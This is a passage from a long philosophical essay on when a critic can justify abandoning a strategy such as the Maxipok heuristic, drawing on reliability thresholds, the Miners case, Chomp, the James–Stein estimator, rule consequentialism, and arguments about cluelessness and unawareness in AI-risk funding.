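This is greater than S when q(B − L) is greater than S − L, which means when

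q > (S − L) / (B − L).

The fraction on the right is the *reliability threshold*. In the Miners case it is (90 − 0) / (100 − 0), or 0.9. A rescuer whose map is right four times out of five should still leave both shafts open, because following the map would save only 80 miners on average. Compared with leaving both open, a correct pick saves 10 more miners and a wrong one saves 90 fewer, so she would have to be right nine times for every time she was wrong to break even.

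The threshold falls if the safe option gets worse or if wrong picks do less harm.

| Case | S | B | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Blocking neither shaft saves only 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Blocking neither shaft saves only 40 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Blocking the wrong shaft still saves 80 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Blocking neither saves 60, and the wrong shaft 50 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 0.20 |
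| Dr. Jill's drugs | 40 | 50 | −100 | 0.93 |

In the third row, the rescuer should toss a coin to choose which shaft to block, because she will be right half the time and needs to be right only 40% of the time. If there were three shafts, with the miners equally likely to be in each, a guess would be right only a third of the time, and she should go back to blocking none. In general, a guess becomes less useful as a critic leaves more candidates open.

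An existence proof shows only that B is greater than S. It does not determine q or L, and Cotton-Barratt's objection to *Beyond Existential Risk* was largely about those two numbers.

Both numbers can make a large difference to a funder. Suppose that its usual grants are worth 10 units each, and that a neglected field contains some grants worth 50 and others worth nothing. The threshold is then 10/50, or 0.2, so the funder should move into the field even if it expects three out of four picks to fail. But suppose that a bad grant in this field speeds up a dangerous technology and is worth −50. The threshold rises to 60/100, or 0.6, and a funder that expects the same failure rate should keep making its usual grants. A critic can therefore sometimes justify a change of strategy by showing that a better option exists and giving a reason to think that wrong picks do little harm. In AI risk, the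 second part is often harder, because people disagree about whether some popular projects reduce the danger or increase it.

If wrong picks vary in value, as they usually do, L in the formula is their average. If the safe option isn't actually safe, as with Maxipok, S is its expected value. Muñoz and Spencer assume a risk-neutral rescuer, and a risk-averse one would want to be right more than 90% of the time. q is how often the chooser is actually right, which may be less often than she thinks if her estimates are noisy. If she has time to find out where the miners are before the water rises, that is a further option with its own drawbacks.

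### Knowing that one ought to block a shaft

Muñoz and Spencer distinguish what a person *objectively ought* to do, given all the facts, from what she *subjectively ought* to do, given what she knows. The Miners case is usually taken to show that a person may be right to do something she knows is objectively wrong. They argue for a stronger conclusion, that even when she knows for certain that she objectively ought to do something, it doesn't follow that she subjectively ought to do it.

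Their argument relies on a premise called *upward monotonicity*. If a person ought to do X, and doing X entails doing Y, then she ought to do Y. For example, someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. The rescuer either objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B, depending on where the miners are. Blocking either one entails blocking a shaft, so she objectively ought to block a shaft, and she can work this out without knowing where the miners are. But she would have to guess which shaft, so it would be irrational for her to block one.

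They give two reasons to accept the premise. The first is that, on the standard account of "ought" in linguistics, a person ought to do X if she does X in all of the best relevant possible worlds. If she is in Paris in all of those worlds, she is also in France in all of them. The second comes from sentences with "not". "You don't have to wear a tie or scarf" entails "You don't have to wear a tie". We should expect this if the premise holds for "have to", and "ought" seems to work like "have to".

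The premise has two well-known counterexamples. Alf Ross pointed out that it implies that if you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. One reply is that this sounds wrong only because people hear it as permission to do either, which they may be reading into the sentence. In the other counterexample, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best thing would be to accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he will never write it, which is worse than declining. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter concluded that he ought to accept and write the review, but that he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer reply that the rescuer's case is different, because if she knew where the miners were, she would block the right shaft.

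Chappell (2020), in *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts*, disagrees. He thinks whether someone objectively ought to do something depends on what would actually happen if she did it. Suppose the rescuer would choose the wrong shaft if she blocked one. Then blocking a shaft would kill everyone, so it can't be true that she ought to do it. He also argues that Muñoz and Spencer answer the wrong question, because they ask what she should do if she knew everything, and knowing everything would change her situation.

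In the comments, Doug Portmore replied with a case of Jackson's. Raising both hands would be best, raising neither would be acceptable, and raising only the left would be a disaster, but an evil person plans to raise only the left. Portmore thinks this person clearly ought to raise his left hand, since he ought to raise both. Chappell agreed that he ought to raise both but denied that this implies he ought to raise the left. Spencer allowed that one could define an "ought" that works as Chappell wants, but doubted that the English word ever has this meaning. Chappell suspected that the disagreement was largely about words.

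The disagreement between Chappell and Muñoz and Spencer matters little to someone deciding whether to abandon a strategy. Chappell denies that the rescuer ought to block a shaft in any sense that should guide her. Muñoz and Spencer think she objectively ought to block one, but that this should not guide her. Both sides agree that "yes" would be bad advice if she could ask only whether to block a shaft, and not which one.

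"Give up Maxipok" is the same kind of advice. A funder could follow it by switching to something better or to something much worse. Even a funder that is sure the best option lies elsewhere does not yet know whether its own switch would be an improvement.

### When general advice is safe to follow

However, some general advice is safe. In another case from Muñoz and Spencer, an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves. The rescuer thinks they are equally likely to be in either cave, and they will all freeze to death if she does nothing. If her team tries the empty cave first, 50 climbers die before help arrives. Ten more die on the way down unless the team brings snowmobiles.

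| | Saved if the team tries the right cave first | Saved if it tries the wrong cave first |
|---|---|---|
| With snowmobiles | 100 | 50 |
| Without snowmobiles | 90 | 40 |

She doesn't know the best plan, because she doesn't know which cave to try first, but she knows that it includes snowmobiles. She should send them, since they save ten people whichever cave she picks. Blocking a shaft in the Miners case is also part of the best plan, but its value depends entirely on choosing the right shaft.

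Muñoz and Spencer propose that a person should do X if she knows that X makes things better whatever she chooses in her other, independent decisions. They admit that this rule can fail. Suppose the rescuer has a long record of choosing the empty cave 90% of the time when she sends snowmobiles, but only 50% of the time when she does not. Sending them saves 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 climbers on average, while leaving them behind saves 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65, so she should leave them behind. To avoid this failure, the rule could apply only when doing X does not change the probabilities of her other choices.

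A critic who cannot name the best strategy may still have useful advice if one improvement helps under every strategy the chooser might adopt. For example, a funder that can't decide between two research fields might know that faster payments would help grantees in both. It should make that change now, without waiting to settle which field is better. The improvement gives it no reason to leave the field it is already in.

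### The novice and the chess champion

Some philosophers go further and doubt that a person can do the best thing if she can't identify it. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) used her example of the novice facing Karpov to argue against objective consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. She argued that people cannot produce the best consequences available to them, just as the novice cannot beat Karpov. If "ought" implies "can", it is not true that they ought to produce them.

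On her account, being able to do something means roughly that choosing to do it makes success very likely, though not necessarily certain. For example, Pete Sampras could serve an ace against most tennis players, although he would sometimes miss.

The philosopher Erik Carlson replied with the example of a locked safe whose combination is 448-961-5237. Anyone can dial those digits, and doing so opens the safe, so perhaps even a person who doesn't know the combination can open it. Andrić (2016) sided with Howard-Snyder on this point, using an example from Eric Wiland. You can press every key needed to type an article explaining how to cure AIDS. If that meant you could write the article, ordinary morality would surely require you to write it, but it doesn't.

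But Andrić rejected her conclusion. He argued that objective consequentialism requires the novice to play particular moves, all of which she can play, but does not also require her to perform an act under the description "producing the best consequences". Howard-Snyder had objected that this reading turns the theory into a huge list of duties with nothing in common, such as moving a pawn or checking one's email. Andrić answered that the duties do share a basis, because each is a duty on account of having the best consequences.

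In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, Qizilbash thought Howard-Snyder should have taken more seriously the defence that objective consequentialism covers only acts people can perform. But he also thought that arguments about "ought" and "can" discredit even this version of the theory. In a later book chapter, Andrić himself argued that the considerations behind "ought implies can" count against objective consequentialism, even if the principle does not.

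A critic of a strategy can accept either view of ability. If Howard-Snyder is right, an act that the chooser can't identify is not one of her options, so she can't be criticized for not choosing it. If Carlson is right, it is one of her options, but she still can't choose it on purpose. In either case, what she should do depends on the stakes as well as her chance of success. A novice with a one-in-a-thousand chance against Karpov can't beat him in any ordinary sense, but she may as well play if losing does her no harm. The rescuer in the Miners case would succeed half the time, but she should not try, because more miners would die if she guessed wrong.

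### Chomp

Mathematicians have for decades proved that things exist without identifying them, and their experience gives some idea of what such proofs are good for. In the game of Chomp, two players take turns eating a rectangular chocolate bar whose bottom-left square is poisoned. A player picks any remaining square and eats it, along with everything above it and to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

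The first player can always win if the bar has more than one square. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, give the standard proof. Suppose the first player eats only the top-right square. Either this is a winning move, or the second player has a winning reply. Any reply would have removed the top-right square anyway, so the first player could have made that bite at the start and left the same position. The first player therefore has a winning opening move in either case, but the proof does not identify it.

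For some bars, people have found the winning move by other means. If the bar has two rows, the first player eats the last square of the upper row, leaving it one square shorter than the lower row, and restores that difference on every later turn. On a square bar, the first player eats the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. According to *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (Garg, 2026), mathematicians know the game's complete structure only in special cases like these.

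Three rows are much harder. David Gale, who introduced the game in 1974, reported a complete analysis of three-row bars up to 100 squares long. Each had exactly one winning opening move, and he asked whether this was true of all bars. Brouwer's page *The game of Chomp* explains that an 8-by-10 bar has more than one. But computers found only one on every three-row bar up to 130,000 squares long. In May 2026, Sheiner proved in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* that every three-row bar has only one, and checked the proof in the programming language Lean.

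The theorem still doesn't give a simple formula for the move. On a bar three rows high and four squares long, the first player should leave rows of 4, 2 and 2. On a three-row bar 100 squares long, Sheiner's result rules out the 100 squares in the bottom row, but a player has to calculate step by step to find the right one among the other 200. For four-row bars up to 3,000 squares long, Garg's program took about 70 minutes on a laptop to list all 961,619,972 losing positions for the player to move.

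Bodwin and Grossman studied whether finding a winning move is hard in principle, using a wider class of games in which players remove items from any partially ordered set that has a smallest item. The proof that the first player can win applies to all of these games. But finding a winning move is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no time limit. Most computer scientists think no fast method exists for such problems. Chomp itself could be easier than the wider class, though *Combinatorial Game Complexity* (2015) reports no fast algorithm for it.

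The existence proof did change a few things in practice. A player who is offered the choice should go first, and anyone searching for a winning opening knows that one exists. On a bar of moderate size, a computer can check each possible opening until it finds one that wins. Funders can't check strategies for the long-term future this way, because nobody can play out the next million years to see how each strategy turns out.

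Guessing also carries unusually little risk in Chomp. Against a perfect opponent, every opening except a winning one loses, so the first player has no safe option to give up. In the formula, S equals L, so the reliability threshold is zero. On a three-row bar 100 squares long, a random guess among the 200 remaining squares would have a 1 in 200 chance of being right and would still be worth making.

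### The James–Stein estimator

An example from statistics better matches the position of someone who already has a good strategy. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of several unknown quantities and wants to estimate them with the smallest total squared error. The obvious method is to use the measurements as they are. In the 1950s, Charles Stein proved that when there are at least three quantities, another method does better on average, whatever the true values are.

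The first form of the result was partly an existence proof. As Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) recount, it concerned estimates of the form

(1 − a / (|x|² + b)) x,

where x is the list of measurements and |x|² is the sum of their squares. These beat the obvious method if a is "sufficiently small" and b "sufficiently large", but the result did not include usable values for either. In 1961, Willard James and Stein sharpened it. If each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1, and there are p quantities, the statistician can set b to zero and use any a between 0 and 2(p − 2). That gave statisticians an identified alternative.

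The new method had an obvious flaw in that it could push estimates past zero. With five quantities and a set to 3, if the squares of the measurements add up to 10, the method multiplies every measurement by 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, which pulls them all towards zero. But if the squares add up to 1, it multiplies them by −2, which flips their signs and doubles their size. The *positive-part* version replaces any negative multiplier with zero. It dominates the original James–Stein method, meaning that its average error is never larger and sometimes smaller.

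Statisticians then learned that another method dominates the positive-part version too. Shao and Strawderman (1994), in *Improving on the James-Stein Positive-Part Estimator*, say that this followed from results Lawrence Brown published in 1971, and that people had assumed it much earlier. In this problem, a method that nothing dominates has to be a smooth function of the measurements, and the positive-part version has a kink where the multiplier reaches zero. This proves that a better method exists without describing one. Brown and Mary Ellen Bock published results in 1988 which imply that one common way of proving a method better could never succeed here. Shao and Strawderman wrote down a better method in 1994.

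For the 23 years between Brown's results and theirs, a statistician could be certain that the positive-part method was suboptimal and still be right to use it. Going back to the original James–Stein method or to the raw measurements would have been a mistake, because the positive-part version dominates both. Statisticians proposed other methods during those years, but nobody showed that any of them dominated the positive-part version. Brown's proof was useful to people looking for new methods, because it established that a better one existed, but other statisticians had no reason to change the method they used.

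After 1994, statisticians had an identified alternative that was never worse, so the case for switching should have been as strong as such cases get. Twenty years later, Hansen (2014), in *Shrinkage Efficiency Bounds*, still described the original method and its positive-part version as the most famous of their kind. He listed Shao and Strawderman's among many others and said that they are difficult to rank. This is only weak evidence about what statisticians do, because a famous method isn't necessarily widely used. But a method can dominate another by a very small margin, and a statistician with a simple formula that works well might reasonably decide that a slightly better one isn't worth the extra trouble.

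## Standards for judging acts and rules for choosing them

The positive-part method fell short of the standard in Brown's proof, but statisticians still needed a method to use. Ethics also separates standards from methods. A *criterion of rightness* is a standard for what makes an act right, while a *decision procedure* is a method for choosing what to do. Act consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it, is a criterion. It holds that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than anything else the person could have done. Someone can accept this criterion and still choose what to do by following rules. According to Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, nearly all consequentialists think people should choose this way.

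The distinction between standards for judging acts and rules for choosing them is older than the terms now used for it. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) quotes Henry Sidgwick's remark that the goal that supplies the criterion need not always be "the end at which we consciously aim". He also quotes John Austin, who wrote in the nineteenth century that no sound utilitarian had ever wanted a lover to kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal".

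In 1971, R. Eugene Bales used the distinction to defend act-utilitarianism, the form of act consequentialism that counts only wellbeing. Critics had objected that people don't have time to work out the consequences of all their options. Bales replied that the theory is an account of what makes acts right, and that such an account can be correct even if it is a poor guide to choosing them. Similarly, the best investment may be the one that earns the most, but an investor can't pick shares using that definition alone.

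In 1984, Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist" who acts out of love for his family and friends, without calculating, but who would change how he lives if he came to think that another way open to him did more good. R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. On the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned. On the critical level, when they have time and information, they decide which principles to learn and what to do when principles conflict. Funders also work on two levels. Programme staff apply a bar to hundreds of proposals, and senior staff occasionally ask whether the bar is right.

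### What a counterexample can refute

A criterion is a claim about every act it covers, so one counterexample refutes it. Suppose someone proposed that an act is right if and only if it gives the highest probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to form the Strong World Government has to reject that criterion.

A procedure for choosing acts may be worth following even if it sometimes leads to a wrong act. Hooker gives the example of a boss who asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and you are nearly certain that the truth will annoy her and that she would never discover a lie. Lying has the higher expected value, so a rule against lying leads you to an act that is wrong under expected-value consequentialism. The rule may still be worth having, because people who lied whenever they thought it would help would often misjudge, and nobody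 could rely on what they said.

Cotton-Barratt had this distinction in mind when he said that a heuristic cannot be false. But people can be wrong about how good a heuristic is, and counterexamples are part of the evidence. How much each one matters depends on how often such cases arise and how much is lost in each. Hooker compares two procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. One produces 990 of the best possible acts and 10 disasters, while the other never produces the best act but always comes close. If the best acts are worth 10 units each and the near misses 9, the second procedure yields 9,000 units. The first yields 9,900 from its successes, so it is worse overall if its disasters average below −90.

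Cotton-Barratt's test of how often a heuristic gives good answers is therefore incomplete. A follower of Maxipok might choose well in hundreds of small grants and then support a permanent world government that does more harm than all those grants did good.

### How to score a procedure

To score a procedure, we need to predict what its users will do when they try to follow it. For a rule R and a particular group of users,

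Score(R) = the sum, over all situations s and acts a, of P(s) × P(a if these users try to follow R in s) × V(a in s), minus C(R).

P(s) is the probability that the situation arises, and V is the value of the act's results. C(R) measures the drawbacks of having the rule that do not come from the acts, such as the time people spend applying it. For these users, a rule with a higher score is better.

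The second probability allows for misuse of R. If people always followed R correctly, it would be 1 for the act that R recommends and 0 for every other act. But people may lack information, miscalculate or favour themselves. Hooker thinks bias leads people to underestimate both the size and the probability of the harms they do to others.

C(R) can be large. Hooker imagines spending months deciding between two cheap bicycles while losing 45 minutes every working day by walking. The lost time outweighs any benefit of choosing the better bicycle. He also counts the time and effort of teaching rules, which grow as the rules become more numerous or complicated, and the effects of other people knowing which rules someone follows. If everyone broke promises whenever they calculated that it was for the best, people would put a lot of effort into protecting themselves from each other.

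A more accurate rule can produce worse results than a cruder one. Suppose a company delays any version of its AI model that fails a safety test. Out of 100 failures, 80 are false alarms and 20 are real faults. Each delay costs 1 unit, and releasing a version with a real fault costs 20. A manager proposes letting staff release a version if they judge the failure to be a false alarm. The staff, who are keen to release, clear 72 of the false alarms but also 5 of the real faults. The exception raises the number of correct decisions from 20 to 87, but it also raises the total cost from 100 units to 123.

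| Rule | False alarms delayed | Real faults delayed | Real faults released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay every version that fails | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Exception, applied without error | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Exception, applied by the actual staff | 8 | 15 | 5 | 123 |

The manager is right that the old rule is suboptimal, since 80 of the 100 delays achieve nothing. The exception is an identified alternative that the company could adopt tomorrow, but it would make things worse. The company should adopt it if the staff wrongly cleared only three real faults, which would bring the total to 85, but not if they cleared four, which would bring it to 104. If investigating each failure also added a quarter of a unit to the total, the company should adopt the exception only if the staff made no more than two such mistakes.

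Karlan (2020) defends a similar view of reasoning in general. He argues that people often reason more accurately when they use heuristics than when they try to follow more ideal rules, and that an ideally rational adviser would tell them to use the heuristics.

The score also depends on who the users are. Hooker points out that act consequentialists choose a procedure for each person separately, based on its effects when that person adopts it. Rule consequentialists instead choose one procedure for everybody. The two approaches can lead to different choices, because a less eager team might apply the exception well, and the same company would then have reason to give two teams different rules. The claim that maxipok is a good heuristic is therefore incomplete until its defenders specify who would use it and what they are comparing it with.

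### Objections to the distinction

Hooker is uneasy about theories that prescribe rules but give them no role in what makes acts right. Suppose you tell your boss the truth, following the rule the theory recommends, but your act is wrong under the theory. Calling an act wrong normally means condemning it, yet you chose it by following the recommended rule. Act consequentialists usually reply that whether to blame you is a separate question, which depends on whether blaming you would do the most good. Hooker finds this even stranger, because it means that someone could follow the recommended procedure, do the right act, and still be a proper target of blame if blaming them had good effects. He admits that none of this is inconsistent but calls it "extremely counterintuitive".

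Hooker's solution is rule consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose widespread acceptance would have the highest expected value. The code includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters, so nobody has to let someone die to keep a minor promise. Critics object that a consequentialist theory should not require people to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that the case for his theory starts from how well it fits our moral convictions, not from a commitment to maximize the good.

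Funders have less at stake in this argument than moral philosophers do, because they are mainly deciding where to send money and don't need to assign blame. But they face a practical version of the problem, because staff who know that a rule is only a means to an end will be tempted to depart from it whenever they think they see an exception. In the safety-test example, a sensible exception led to a loss because of this temptation.

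Feldman raises a different problem by objecting that most people can't finish an expected-value calculation. Bales's reply defends expected value as a standard for judging acts, but not as a rule people can use to choose them.

Comparing two rules by their expected value seems harder than comparing two acts, because we also have to predict how people will misapply each rule. If we can't do the simpler calculation, we probably can't do this one. But where results come in, we can often observe the difference between two rules without calculating either score from scratch. The company can look back at the versions its staff cleared and count how many had real faults, without listing every possible outcome of a release.

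The philosopher Holly Smith, whose work supplied the case of Dr. Jill, distinguishes two senses in which a moral principle can be usable. It is usable in the core sense if a person can use it to reach a decision, given what she believes. It is usable in the extended sense only if the act she chooses is also the one the principle requires. The company's staff can always use the exception in the core sense, because they always reach a verdict, but they fail to use it in the extended sense in the 13 of 100 cases where that verdict is wrong.

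Smith proposes keeping a theory of what makes acts right and adding a set of decision guides for people who are uncertain. Each person uses the best guide she can apply. This answers part of Feldman's charge, since "maximize expected value" can be one guide among several. People then need a way to rank the guides, which again requires evidence about how well each one works.

### "It is only a heuristic"

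Calling Maxipok a heuristic means it doesn't have to be right in every case, but its defenders still have to show that people do better with it than with an alternative. If it were enough to answer every counterexample by saying that nobody expected the rule to work every time, people could defend any rule that way, including "Fund the applicant whose name comes first in the alphabet."

A heuristic's success also doesn't show that it identifies what makes choices good. Thorstad observes that people sometimes do fairly well by taking the default option, but that nobody would say being the default makes an option right. A default stops being useful if whoever sets it starts to choose badly, and a person who had mistaken it for the standard might not notice. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist avoids this mistake because he would change his habits if they stopped doing good.

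The most direct evidence against a heuristic is that comparable people who follow another rule get better results. The comparison has to include the size of the errors, since a rule that usually does well can still be worse overall because of rare disasters. It should also include everyone who tried to follow each rule, because counting only those who used it well would make the company's exception look better than it is.

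A critic can also show that a rule's errors occur in cases that users could recognize beforehand, which supports restricting the rule. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* (2025), Thorstad distinguishes the problems to which a rule can be coherently applied from the smaller set in which using it is rational. The technology company Cisco had a rule of buying only companies with at most 75 employees, at least three quarters of them engineers. A restaurant chain could follow the same rule, but doing so would probably be foolish. Likewise, Maxipok might work well for choosing among research grants but badly for judging whether to create a permanent world government.

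People who sincerely apply the same rule to the same question sometimes reach opposite answers, as Maxipok's followers do about slowing AI down. If such disagreement is common, their choices depend mostly on their other beliefs rather than on the rule. A heuristic's defenders should also explain why they need a simple rule. If their reason is a shortage of time, for example, their case for the rule weakens when they get more staff.

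High stakes also weaken the case for following simple rules. Askell (2017), in *Act utilitarianism*, recommends simple maxims for everyday tasks but would keep the utilitarian criterion in view for large decisions. Thorstad illustrates the difference with an example. It makes sense to buy a satisfactory apple in a few seconds instead of a better one in a few hours, but it is much less obvious that anyone should buy an orchard that way. Making grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars is more like buying the orchard. A large funder that follows Maxipok therefore can't rely on the usual excuse that thinking harder would take too much time and effort. It needs some reason to believe that thinking harder would not lead to better choices.

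### Cluelessness

All of these tests require someone to check the rule's results. Maxipok's most important results, if it has any, lie in the far future, where nobody can check them. Under *deep uncertainty*, the evidence does not settle the probabilities, or even the list of possible outcomes, so we may have no reason to think that any heuristic leads towards the good.

In a 2016 paper on cluelessness, the philosopher Hilary Greaves separated a harmless form of this problem from a serious one. Helping an elderly woman across the road delays traffic, which changes who meets whom and which children people conceive. One of those children could become a genocidal dictator, but helping her could just as easily prevent the birth of one. Since we have no more reason to expect one outcome than the other, we can ignore both. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness. In *complex* cluelessness, we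 have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Her example is paying for bed nets against malaria, which saves lives but also affects population size in ways that could be good or bad for later generations.

AI safety work belongs mostly in the second group. Research on controlling AI systems may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also make companies complacent or help them build more powerful models sooner. There is some evidence for each of these specific reasons for and against the research, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they balanced exactly.

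Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, ask how we can choose rationally, even about when to get up, if we are clueless about the long-term effects of our acts. Getting up early might make a philosopher productive enough to influence readers for thousands of years. If such effects make up most of an act's expected value, we seem unable to choose at all. We could assign precise probabilities anyway, but the right choice might then depend on whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe or sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance, and nobody can tell probabilities that small apart.

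Using a range of probabilities doesn't help much either. If an act is permissible whenever it is best on at least one probability in the range, Thorstad and Mogensen think almost anything becomes permissible, including spending a day poisoning pigeons in the park. If an act has to be best on every probability in the range, almost no act is permissible.

Thorstad and Mogensen suggest asking instead how a person should decide. Following the economist Herbert Simon, they distinguish *substantive* rationality, which concerns what to do, from *procedural* rationality, which concerns how to decide. A person can choose the rational option in an irrational way. For instance, an investor may buy the shares that his evidence supports, but do so because mysterious voices told him to. They think we often know which procedure is sensible even when we don't know which act is best. For example, someone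 with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long term, while someone with $500 should hand the decision to a larger organization if possible. Someone deciding whether to get up should gather no evidence and think only about the morning.

Saving effort explains part of this. The rest comes from statistics, where using more information can make predictions worse. The average squared error of a model's predictions breaks down as

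expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a model's tendency to predict too high or too low. Variance is how much its predictions would change if we fitted it to a different sample of data. Apart from irreducible error, which is the same for every model, the expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, and a complicated model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 16. The simple rule's error is 9 + 1 = 10, and the complicated model's is 1 + 16 = 17. The complicated model's average prediction is closer to the truth, but its error is larger because it fits accidents in the data. Models of the far future need many variables and assumptions, so their variance is likely to be high.

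This defence of Maxipok is weaker than it may seem. Thorstad and Mogensen use it mainly to explain why people can often ignore the long term, whereas Maxipok is a rule about the long term. For a donor with a billion dollars, they recommend the detailed modelling that a simple rule is supposed to replace. The arithmetic also requires an estimate of the simple rule's bias. If the bias were 30 instead of 3, the rule's error would be 901. Statisticians normally measure bias by testing predictions against observations but, as Thorstad and Mogensen say, nobody has observed the long-term effects of anything similar.

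Institutions have developed methods for problems where they can't trust their probabilities. The Thames Estuary 2100 project had to decide how to improve London's flood wall so that it would last until the end of the century, although climate models could not reliably predict local water levels. In one such method, robust decision-making, planners build a model of the system and list some candidate policies, such as different wall heights. They simulate each policy in many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and use the failures to design new candidates. Then they repeat the process until further rounds add little. (Robust satisficing, a related method, looks for options that remain good enough even if the estimates are badly wrong.)

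Critics ask why planners don't simply maximize expected utility. Thorstad replies that these methods are procedures for choosing acts and don't compete with expected utility as a criterion for judging them. A procedure can have the highest expected utility even if its users never calculate expected utility. This reply works well for London's flood planners, who don't know how high the water will rise but do know what a flood is and roughly what it costs. Someone comparing two civilizations a million years from now may not know even that much about them.

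### Unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni developed the strongest version of the objection in a series of posts on what he calls *unawareness*. Many possible outcomes of our actions have never occurred to us, and we have thought of others only in outline, such as "AI takes over", which covers a huge variety of futures. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that once we take this into account, we can't compare the expected values of any two strategies.

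*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the argument in three steps. First, to prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone it affects, we need some reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would find it has the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason. Third, our understanding of the consequences across the whole future is that coarse. Concern for everyone's good therefore gives us no more reason to choose one action than another.

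This example is adapted from DiGiovanni. Suppose a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from a future in which AI has disempowered humans to one that benevolent humans control, and 1 point to one that malevolent humans control. All reasonable estimates put the benevolent future 5 to 50 units better than the AI-controlled one, and the malevolent future 20 to 200 units worse. The project is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 0.01 × 20 = 4.8 at best and 0.1 × 5 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.5 at worst. Many people would choose a figure near the middle of each range and conclude that the project is good. DiGiovanni thinks that nothing justifies choosing those figures over the others, so we should not rank the project above or below doing nothing.

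He applies the same reasoning to heuristics. Saying that a heuristic favours an action does not explain why the action would have better consequences. In *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a short reply to Thorstad and Mogensen, he rejects their two main arguments. He thinks our sense of which procedures work well is extremely unreliable when the results lie in the far future. He also calls the trade-off between bias and variance irrelevant when our models leave out what matters most. "Irrelevant" is too strong, because leaving things out is one cause of bias, which the trade-off already includes. But he is right that the trade-off can't favour a simple rule until someone establishes an upper bound on the rule's bias.

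Greaves and MacAskill see nothing special about unawareness. They say that, as with ordinary uncertainty, we lack information about what will happen but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are weighing. Some people hope instead that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out. DiGiovanni points out that discovering a new consideration should change our view of the ones we haven't discovered, and there is no reason for that change to leave them exactly balanced.

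Richard Ngo objects that the argument would wrongly imply that people are clueless about ordinary decisions, since they fail to foresee many consequences of those too. DiGiovanni accepts that ordinary decisions and attempts to improve the far future differ in degree. He trusts intuition where people understand how an action produces its effects and have often succeeded in similar situations. He argues that neither condition holds for the far future, and that the history of attempts to improve it is full of discoveries that reversed earlier conclusions. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up superintelligent AI to prevent other catastrophes.

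AI risk falls somewhere between these cases. Bostrom's argument for Maxipok depends on the answers to two questions. The first is whether better security will stop thieves from stealing a model next year, a fairly ordinary question where people can learn from their mistakes. The second, whether a future with humans in control will contain more good than one without them, is far less ordinary.

One entrant in a 2026 essay competition on the argument compared impartial altruists to chess players. A player who has no idea what a grandmaster would do can still have a good reason for a move, such as that it protects the king. This is true, but players trust that protecting the king is good because people have played millions of games and seen who won. A closer comparison would be a new game with no record of results, where it would be much less clear that protecting the king was a good idea.

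Gregory Lewis suggests that our judgements need only be slightly better than chance. This is true if a good pick gains as much as a bad pick loses, compared with doing nothing, because the reliability threshold is then one half. DiGiovanni doubts that we have evidence of being above that threshold. Success at near-term forecasting is some evidence, but he doesn't know how to weigh it against the biases in which possibilities occur to us. People also don't know whether good and bad picks have effects of similar size, as Lewis's reply requires.

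The competition drew 76 essays, and *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that Elliott Thornley won the $2,500 first prize. The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, so the result is only modest evidence that the argument survived, but nobody appears to have produced a reply that most participants accept.

If DiGiovanni is right, Maxipok loses its main justification, and so does every rival that aims at the good of the whole future. A critic could no longer say that Maxipok's users would do more good by pursuing "grand challenges", because nobody could compare the two. The argument could still support abandoning both for an approach with a different basis. DiGiovanni notes that values such as honesty and compassion still give people reasons to act. He also says that people willing to set aside the consequences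 they are clueless about should arguably put near-term causes first. That is a specific alternative, but it needs a principled way to decide which consequences to set aside. A donor might count the lives that bed nets save and ignore their effects on extinction risk, but someone else could divide up the consequences differently and reach the opposite conclusion.

Someone might also keep working on AI risk because no one has offered anything better. DiGiovanni distinguishes this from believing that the work is good in expectation, even if the person does the same work either way, because people who are honest about their reason will be more open to a better option. He suggests that researchers could look for one by testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered important new considerations at different rates, to see which methods still work as discoveries become more frequent.

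## When to stop looking for something better

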